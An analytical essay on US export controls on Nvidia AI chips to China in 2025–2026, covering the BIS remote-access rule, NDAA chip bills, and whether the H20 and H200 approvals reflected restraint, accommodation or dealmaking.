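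Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in the second week of November, after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect the company of helping China get restricted chips and the former executive of spying for Beijing, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Beijing denies the spying allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

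The case mattered for policy because it drew attention to a gap that officials had left open for years. Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered computing outside China because they feared the allegations would lead Washington to restrict it.

The allegations also set two cabinet members against each other. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, which put pressure on Lutnick, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Lawmakers were already criticising Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. Two people told Reuters that White House officials were discussing whether to push him out. The Commerce and Justice Departments replied in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce had begun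 investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. They said Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month after that request.

BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips the same day. On 17 November, Kress, who was running Nvidia in Huang's place, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast.

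The halt in shipments mattered more than the forecast, because Nvidia had also left these sales out of its August forecast and then sold $2.4 billion of the chips. AsiaOne noted that Kress did not explain why shipments had stopped or say whether they might resume. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, came closest to giving a reason when he said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). He may have meant Washington's security concerns, Beijing's or both.

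Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, days after Jones had said it did not intend to, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). Nvidia said the board had heard from "senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no security risk. The board also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls.

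### How the remote-access rule works

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that before November, American controls did not clearly cover chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. On 12 January 2026, the day before BIS issued its H200 policy, the House had passed a bill to close this gap. The bill would have let BIS regulate foreigners' online access to controlled goods, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but the Senate had not passed it.

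BIS's new rule avoids the problem by controlling the chips that go into a data centre. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. A company counts as based in a place if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

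"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The score of a single chip shows how low that is:

- H200: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = about 200 chips

The B300's score is an estimate. A Chinese company renting 10,000 B300s, a modest cluster for a leading AI developer, would be using about 50 times the threshold.

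BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing a customer's work among several sites. The rule also covers changes of use after export, which means an operator cannot buy the chips for a Malaysian customer and later rent them to a Chinese one. A chip stays under the rule even when a manufacturer builds it into a foreign server, because BIS dropped its usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content.

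BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, saying that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies even if the chips' final user has no connection to China.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Morrison Foerster describes the exemption only for the five-country requirement, so an American company that rented 1,000 B300s in Malaysia to a Chinese customer would presumably still be subject to the remote-access requirement, which applies worldwide.

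The rule has several dates:

- **16 November 2026:** BIS filed it for public inspection.
- **19 November 2026:** It was published and took effect.
- **19 January 2027:** Public comments close.
- **17 February 2027:** The 90 days end in which data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence.

The licence requirement will be hardest to enforce at existing data centres. Their operators already have the chips, and some may never have dealt directly with an American seller. BIS warned that operators without a licence would "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat mainly to companies that need Nvidia's next generation of chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

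The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export controls, but it said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that this rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Coming days after Bessent's criticism of Lutnick, the statement suggests that the White House had taken control of the matter from Commerce. Commerce may also have been disowning a rule it did not want.

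### What stayed in force

The January policy on the H200 survived all of this. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists affects it, and *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Washington still allowed the chip into China case by case. The 25% tariff comes from a separate proclamation, which a BIS rule cannot repeal. BIS did formally withdraw most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, after officials said in May 2025 that they would not enforce it.

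In December, Nvidia could still apply for licences, and BIS could still grant them. AMD could also apply for them for the MI325X, since Kress spoke only for Nvidia. Both companies could also keep selling China chips too weak to need a licence, such as the workstation cards that Chinese companies had ordered by the million in the autumn.

This produced an odd combination of policies. BIS had approved 150,000 H200s for Tencent and its subsidiaries to use in China, but it now required a licence before a data centre in Singapore could receive chips with the combined performance of 760 H200s to serve Tencent. This makes some sense because the rented chips were often Blackwells, which are a generation newer than the H200. But the threshold is based on total performance regardless of generation, so the requirement also applies to a data centre full of H200s.

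### The bills in the defence act

Congress was working on the same problem by a slower route. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policy for the military, and members attach other measures to it because it nearly always becomes law. Three chip bills are in the final text for 2027:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips.
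- **The Chip Security Act** would require companies to track advanced chips, so that they could tell when someone had diverted one.
- **The MATCH Act** would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The first would have little immediate effect on what China receives, because Trump had already refused to allow Blackwell sales. But he could reverse those refusals, and in August 2025 he had been open to selling a weakened Blackwell. If he signed the bill in December 2026, he could not allow such a sale until at least the middle of 2028.

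The pause would not affect the January policy, because the H200 is less powerful than a Blackwell. Congress's new power to review exports might still affect it, depending on which chips the final text covers and whether enough members want to block a particular licence.

The other two bills could change more. McGuire told Reuters that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still ban American technology in several important chipmaking tools that suppliers can now export to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). That would slow the Chinese chipmakers that Beijing was protecting from Nvidia. McGuire also said the legislation would require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips. This would give BIS's November rule a firmer legal basis, and a later administration could not simply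 withdraw it.

The Chip Security Act might make Beijing less willing to accept American chips. Chinese regulators had cited an earlier version when they accused Nvidia of building backdoors into the H20. In September, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI made a similar objection, telling congressional leaders that even the impression of growing government control over American technology was harmful, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

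These bills were well advanced before Megaspeed's former executive became publicly known. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March. In July, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). The Chinese government condemned all three measures that month as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

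The defence bill then stalled for reasons unconnected with chips. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The bill was still stalled when Huang resigned.

Support for the chip measures grew quickly after that. On 12 November the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China. On 3 December the measures got the last member's approval they needed, from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He led a hearing with Huang the same day and said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren,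 the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the government as well as Huang, asking why it had let him put national security at risk.

The final text, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. As of 9 December it was still a bill. The House could vote on it that week, and the Senate and Trump would then have to approve it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass the export controls within days.

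### Why the opening narrowed

The scandal, Congress, Beijing's import limits and a change of view in the White House could each have narrowed the relaxation, but some explain the events better than others.

The scandal best explains the timing in Washington. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill. In 2026 the industry lobbied hard again, but the measures stayed in. A company whose chief executive was facing questions about Chinese intelligence was in a poor position to argue for looser controls. The remote-access rule also fits this explanation, since it covered the kind of business Megaspeed ran and the countries where Megaspeed operated. Congress already had these ideas, though, and the bills had wide support before the scandal removed resistance to them.

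It might also explain why Nvidia stopped shipping. An interim chief executive facing investigators would have had good reason to avoid legal but embarrassing sales, and Nvidia's market value had fallen by more than $2 trillion since October, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). If caution was the reason, the halt could end fairly soon now that Huang is back.

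Beijing's limits are at least as good an explanation for the halt. No new American rule prevented the sales, and about 600,000 H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, so there was little point in sending more. But the limits were already in place before November, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the chips under them in the previous quarter. Perhaps the few buyers with Beijing's permission had by then received all the chips they were allowed. Beijing's limits cannot explain the remote-access rule or the bills, because both restrict things that Chinese companies were eager to get.

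There is less evidence that the White House changed its mind about selling chips to China. The strongest evidence is the Treasury's role in the rule, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had defended the H20 licences, and his complaint in November was about a company suspected of smuggling.

Trump did not seem to have changed his mind about the sales either. On 16 November, asked about the dispute between his two secretaries, he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed acting on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. He added that relations with China were very good at the moment and that he could see both sides of the dispute, ABC News reported. Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of his job. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang also said Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board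 about his return. If the administration had turned against the sales, it probably would not have helped their chief advocate get his job back, and it could have withdrawn the January policy at any time.

The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of causes. Beijing's limits had already made the H200 trade small and unreliable, and the scandal then made it politically damaging for Nvidia to continue. In Washington, the scandal gave Congress the chance to pass bills it had been preparing for months and pushed the administration to close the rental gap. Events in the next few months should help to distinguish these causes, because each would have different effects.

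| If this was the main cause | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| The scandal | Nvidia resumes licensed sales once the investigations fade, and its lobbying regains some of its force |
| Congress | The defence bill becomes law with the Blackwell pause intact, and members turn to the H200 licences |
| Beijing's import limits | Sales resume when China lets in the chips held in Hong Kong, whatever Washington does |
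| A change of view in the White House | BIS refuses new H200 licences or repeals the January policy, and adds more Chinese companies to the Entity List |

The defence bill is the least useful of these tests, because Congress might well pass it under any of the four explanations. The H200 licences will be a more useful test. Senators may soon be able to ask Lutnick whether his department is still granting them, because the Senate Banking Committee has asked him to appear on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena if he does not.

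## Was this restraint or dealmaking?

Trump's approvals of H20 and H200 sales look most like deals with Nvidia, and officials defended them as a way to keep China dependent on American technology. They had little to do with restraint as foreign-policy writers use the term. Some evidence suggests that the administration wanted to accommodate Beijing, but it concerns the controls Washington postponed more than the chips it agreed to sell.

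### Restraint and accommodation

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, made the best-known case for restraint in his book *Restraint* (2014). He argued that since the Cold War the United States had tried to preserve its dominance and remake other countries along liberal lines, at great cost and often with bad results. He wanted the country to concentrate on a few dangers: a single power dominating Eurasia, the spread of nuclear weapons, and terrorist groups that target Americans. It could then bring many of its troops home and leave allies to pay for more of their own defence, while keeping command of the sea, air and space. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank founded in 2019, belongs to the same school but puts more weight on diplomacy with rivals.

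Posen wrote eight years before the first chip rule, and his argument could support either side of the debate over it. China is the country most capable of dominating Eurasia, and refusing to sell it chips takes no troops or bases. Someone who agreed with Posen could therefore favour both a smaller American military presence in Asia and strict export controls. But someone who thought American efforts to hold China back were causing much of the rivalry would want to relax the controls.

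Jake Werner, a China specialist at Quincy, is closer to the second position. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* quotes him in its discussion of the Biden-era rules: "Every existing exclusionary initiative, no matter how 'tailored,' inevitably leaves gaps and loopholes." The first two chip rules support his point, since Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to get around the first and BIS then had to write the second. But his criticism also applies to Trump's policy, which continued to exclude China from Blackwell chips and advanced memory and attached tailored conditions to the H200 that had gaps of their own. Objecting to China's exclusion also doesn't justify charging Nvidia 25%.

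Accommodation means conceding something a rival wants to reduce conflict and stabilize relations. A government can do this without giving up primacy. In 1901 Britain gave up a treaty right to share in a canal across Central America and let the United States build and control it alone. Britain still had the world's largest navy and empire, and better relations with Washington allowed it to keep more of its ships near home.

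Restraint describes a country's whole role in the world, so a few chip licences could count as restraint only if they were part of a wider withdrawal from competition with China. Accommodation would be easier to show, because it requires only that Trump allowed the sales mainly to improve relations with Beijing.

### What the administration said it wanted

On 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced that it would get its H20 licences, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which described AI as a race the United States had to win. The plan proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software so that they would not come to rely on rivals. But it also called for stronger enforcement of the chip controls, and described "denying our foreign adversaries access" to advanced computing power as a matter of national security.

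Lutnick and Sacks had just used the argument about allies to defend selling the H20 to China. Sacks said the H20 was too old to count as advanced, which would reconcile the sales with the plan. That defence doesn't work for the H200, whose processing score was more than three times the 2023 licensing threshold.

The National Security Strategy, which the White House released a few days before Trump approved H200 sales to China, has more in common with Posen's book. It criticises earlier governments for seeking permanent American domination of the world and sets a high bar for intervening abroad. But it also calls for the United States to keep its technological lead and for trade with China to concentrate on non-sensitive areas. The H200 is hard to call non-sensitive, because exporting it to China requires a licence, an approved buyer and a laboratory test.

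In his post of 8 December, Trump said the H200 policy would support American jobs and manufacturing, benefit taxpayers and keep America's lead in AI. He reported that Xi had responded positively, but did not give better relations with China as a reason for the policy. He excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips, saying they were not part of "this deal".

A year later, on 20 November 2026, Bessent told CNBC that American AI laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said Trump had taken a "very firm line" by keeping the H200 as the most advanced chip China could buy. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", although in July 2025 he had justified the H20 sales by saying that Huawei already had an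 equivalent.

The best evidence for restraint is that the administration settled for a smaller lead over China. McGuire wrote that selling H200s "effectively ends" the policy of keeping that lead as large as possible. But accepting a smaller lead is not the same as giving it up, and Trump and Bessent both insisted on staying ahead.

### Five explanations

The timing of the H200 approval suggests accommodation. Trump approved the chip less than six weeks after the Busan truce and told Xi himself, and the DigiChina forum counted the approval among the steps that had reduced tensions. Another expert in the Council on Foreign Relations collection to which McGuire contributed said the decision might reflect a broader shift towards China, in which case a shift back could revive the controls. It is less clear that Beijing saw the approval as a favour. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dodged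 a question about it the day after Trump's announcement, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

Others see the relaxation as a transaction. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) reported that export controls "have become bargaining chips in trade negotiations with China" and called the H20 reversal a "stunning concession". Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, told the magazine that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". Rhodium Group analysts distinguished foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries for years, from transactional controls, which a government imposes so that it can trade them away. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are foundational, and the software curbs of May 2025 were transactional. The analysts could not say which kind the H20 block was, because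 officials did not start calling it a bargaining chip until they lifted it.

Supporters of the dominance explanation take at face value the officials' argument that Nvidia's sales would keep China dependent and weaken Huawei. In January 2023, before the Trump administration made this argument, a commentary published by CNAS had already urged Washington to "keep China dependent on U.S. technology" so that it could deny China access when necessary. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that depriving China of American chips would push it to develop better ones. ITIF went further, saying that the restrictions had sped up China's rise.

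A less flattering explanation is that China forced the concession. After the Commerce Department issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips in mid-May 2025, China stopped all rare-earth exports, to every country, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. CEPA's *Chip Export Controls Don't Work* took the H20 reversal as a sign that the controls were "boomeranging", partly because they had exposed the United States to this kind of retaliation. The Rhodium analysts also thought the reversal implicitly acknowledged China's leverage.

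Finally, Nvidia may simply have persuaded the president. The Rhodium Group analysts wrote that the company had gone from being the "chief target" of American technology controls to their "chief influencer". Senator Warren similarly accused the administration of appeasing Huang.

Each explanation predicts different things about what officials would say and ask for, and how the policy would develop. The table lists these predictions, with restraint included for comparison.

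| Explanation | Declared aim | Asked in return | Limits on both countries | Steadiness | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | A narrower American role in the world | Little, or matching steps | Welcome but not essential | Steady, as part of a long withdrawal | Taxpayers, through lower costs and less risk of war |
| Accommodation | Calmer relations | Chinese moderation on other disputes | Likely | Steady while relations are good | Both governments |
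| Transaction | Money or trade gains | A specific payment or concession | Unlikely | Unsteady, since the price can change | Whoever collects the payment |
| Dominance | Chinese dependence and a weaker Huawei | Only that China keep buying | None on the United States | Steady, so that buyers commit | Nvidia and the wider American AI industry |
| Forced concession | Little, or a face-saving reason | An end to Chinese pressure | Unlikely | Changes with the pressure | China |
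| Lobbying | Whatever supports the company's case | Nothing from China | None | Changes with the company's influence | Nvidia |

### Testing the three decisions

The dominance explanation fits what officials said about the H20 reversal of July 2025, since Lutnick and Sacks both talked about keeping Chinese customers away from Huawei. But it poorly explains why the administration interrupted the supply. A government that wants a rival to depend on its products should avoid cutting them off until it really needs to, because each interruption gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. The administration cut off the H20 in April and promised in July to allow sales again, without having won anything that both governments acknowledged.

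Lutnick said China had given magnets in return for the reversal, which would make it a transaction or a forced concession. But Bessent had ruled out any "quid pro quo" when he spoke to the Senate in June, as Rhodium Group noted, and China never confirmed one. Lobbying is an explanation with fewer problems. Nvidia was the obvious beneficiary, Huang saw Trump four days before the announcement, and the officials' arguments closely followed Nvidia's.

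The 15% arrangement is the easiest of the three to classify. Trump asked for money, haggled over the amount and got a promise of payment, so it was a transaction. China was not a party to it and received nothing beyond what officials had promised Nvidia in July. But officials made that promise four weeks before the terms became public, so the arrangement cannot explain it unless they had already discussed a payment in private.

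The evidence on the H200 approval is more mixed. Trump announced the permission and the 25% charge together, called them a deal, and listed only American beneficiaries. But the January rule also caps exports at half of American sales, sets performance ceilings and excludes military users. The administration also kept its controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which would fit an effort to sell finished chips to China while holding back Huawei's production. Rhodium analysts had predicted this combination in July 2025.

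None of the three decisions put matching limits on both countries. The 50% cap and the licence conditions are American rules about American exports. Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers, and it had not promised Washington that it would do so.

The next table gives the results. It lists as beneficiaries the parties that officials could reasonably have expected to gain at the time, because Beijing's later refusals left some of them with very little.

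| Test | H20 reversal, July 2025 | 15% arrangement, August 2025 | H200 approval, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared aim | Keep Chinese developers on American technology | Payment to the country | American jobs, taxpayers and AI leadership |
| Asked in return | Possibly magnets; China did not confirm it | 15% of revenue, from Nvidia and AMD | 25% of the chips' value, from the importer |
| Limits on both countries | None | None | None |
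| Steadiness | Undid a block three months old | Never published as a rule, and replaced by a tariff for the H200 | Still in force a year later |
| Expected beneficiaries | Nvidia, AMD and Chinese AI companies | The Treasury, Nvidia and AMD | Nvidia, the Treasury and approved Chinese companies |
| Best explanation | Lobbying, with dominance as the public argument | Transaction | Transaction and lobbying, within limits that suit dominance |

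Accommodation is not the best explanation for any of them. By definition, it requires conceding something the rival wants, and the administration kept refusing the relief from memory controls that Chinese officials had reportedly requested. It offered finished chips instead, which those officials soon told companies not to buy. Trump may still have thought of the H200 as a favour to Xi. Alibaba and Tencent certainly wanted it and were reportedly pressing their government for access, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

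### "Strategic stability"

The evidence for accommodation is stronger in the wider diplomacy. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump gave Beijing something it wanted by adopting this phrase, which came from China. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* says the White House "echoed the Chinese formulation".

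How much he gave depends on what "strategic stability" means. *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, by Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the two governments' accounts of the summit. In Washington, Liu writes, the term usually refers to reducing the risk of conflict between rivals. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, used it more broadly, to also include keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's "core interests" and recognising each side's path of development. The American fact sheet did not mention Taiwan, which was central to the Chinese account.

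Liu concluded that the United States had emphasised transactions, while China had emphasised status and rules of conduct. The White House's description of the agreement supports the first point. The White House called the new Board of Trade and Board of Investment the "cornerstone" of the agreement and spent most of the document on aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths. It limited the Board of Trade to "non-sensitive goods", which left advanced chips and export controls outside the arrangement meant to stabilise relations.

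Chinese officials kept pressing their broader meaning. During the September talks in Washington, Xi said that on AI the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). American chip controls are an example of guarding against China, and the administration tightened them less than two months later.

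On Taiwan, too, Trump gave less than Xi requested. The ministry said that in September Xi asked the United States to keep to a position of "opposing" Taiwan's independence. In November Trump said that the United States "does not support" it, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Earlier presidents had also used this weaker wording.

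### The AI guardrails

The two governments also began to cooperate on the risks of AI. After the September summit, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and the White House said Xi had agreed to use it too, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Wang confirmed the substance but not the name, saying the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

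The agreement reported from Shenzhen on 19 November is less certain. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

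China's official account does not confirm either version. Xinhua reported that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, but it attributed the passage on AI to Xi, who said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His statement is compatible with what Bessent described, and he would probably not object to Bessent's description, but it is one leader's proposal and does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

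Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how a military pledge would work. It would be hard to verify, because an inspector might find an officer's signature on every order to fire and still be unable to tell whether the officer had weighed the decision or only approved a computer's recommendation. Trump also opposed going much further. On the day of the meeting, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

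If the pledge is real, it limits both countries, which none of the chip decisions did. But it does little to explain why Trump allowed chip sales to China. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and a president can agree on military safeguards with Beijing whether he is relaxing chip controls or tightening them. President Biden tightened them in December 2024, a month after he reached a similar understanding with Xi, in which the two affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

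### Controls that Washington put off

The case for accommodation is stronger for restrictions that the administration delayed. It suspended the affiliates rule as part of the Busan truce, and lawmakers complained that it was refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. In November 2026, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held off on action against Megaspeed to avoid upsetting Beijing. Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, but he seemed to find it reasonable.

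These decisions fit the definition of restraint well, because Beijing clearly wanted to avoid new restrictions and the administration expected calmer relations in return. Suspending the affiliates rule was also a trade, since China suspended its October controls in exchange. Both explanations apply in that case.

There was a limit to what the administration would do for good relations with China. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS issued its rule on rented computing power. A government that put good relations first would probably have waited a week. The meeting was still warm. Ng reported hand-holding and a brief hug, and Bessent said that the spying allegations connected with Huang did not come up. The truce was evidently strong enough to survive a new chip control, which makes it less likely that the H200 sales were needed to protect it.

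### Mixed motives and the order of events

Sorting these decisions into restraint or dealmaking may be misguided, because several officials with different goals made them and one decision can serve several purposes. The Rhodium analysts thought the administration lacked a coordinated technology policy. In the same month that the administration promised to license the H20, BIS had draft measures that would have tightened controls on Huawei and on foreign-owned chip plants in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly describes "mixed signals about what the United States is ultimately trying to accomplish" in January 2026, when BIS eased H200 sales as support grew in Congress for restricting remote access.

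The inconsistency was sometimes obvious. According to the Atlantic Council, Trump approved the H200 for export to China on the same day that federal prosecutors in Houston had announced, that morning, that they had broken up an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s.

But mixed motives do not make restraint and dealmaking equally good explanations, because the two imply different timing for the policy changes. Four moments help to distinguish between them.

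In early July 2025, the administration lifted its software curbs in return for rare-earth licences, but it kept the H20 block until after Huang had met Trump. This timing is evidence against the view that the need for rare earths forced the H20 concession.

China's leverage was probably at its strongest of the year in late October, because it had just announced worldwide rare-earth controls and Trump was about to meet Xi. Under either the accommodation or the forced-concession explanation, we would expect Trump to offer chips at Busan, but he left them out of the talks. The lobbying explanation also fits poorly, since Huang had asked for Blackwell sales and didn't get them. The best explanation is the security objections of Trump's advisers, which none of the five explanations includes. Nvidia could get what it wanted only when those objections were weaker or the chip was older.

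By December China had already suspended its October controls, so Trump was not responding to a new emergency when he approved the H200. He may have wanted to reward Xi for keeping the truce. But he demanded a higher payment than in August and took it from Nvidia, which makes more sense if he saw the company as the other party to the deal.

In November 2026, relations with Beijing were good, and the trade truce had been extended. The main change was in Nvidia's standing in Washington, as the company was in the middle of a scandal. The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) described a cabinet rift over China policy just before the summit. The administration then tightened its rules on rented chips. This is roughly what one would expect if the policy depended on Nvidia's influence, but the scandal had also exposed a gap in the controls that officials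 had security reasons to close.

Lobbying therefore explains the timing best, and dealmaking explains why the approvals came with a price. The dominance argument gave officials a strategic reason to agree with Nvidia, and it helps explain why they allowed older chips but kept the equipment and memory controls. Without it, Huang would have been asking the president to weaken a security policy to help one company's sales, which cabinet members would have found harder to defend.

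This ranking could change if records of the private talks showed that Beijing had made the H20 or H200 a condition of the truce. A more immediate test would come in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi planned to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reported that the future of the tariff truce would probably be decided there. Trading a chip control for a longer truce would be a much clearer accommodation of Beijing than allowing the H20 or H200 sales was.
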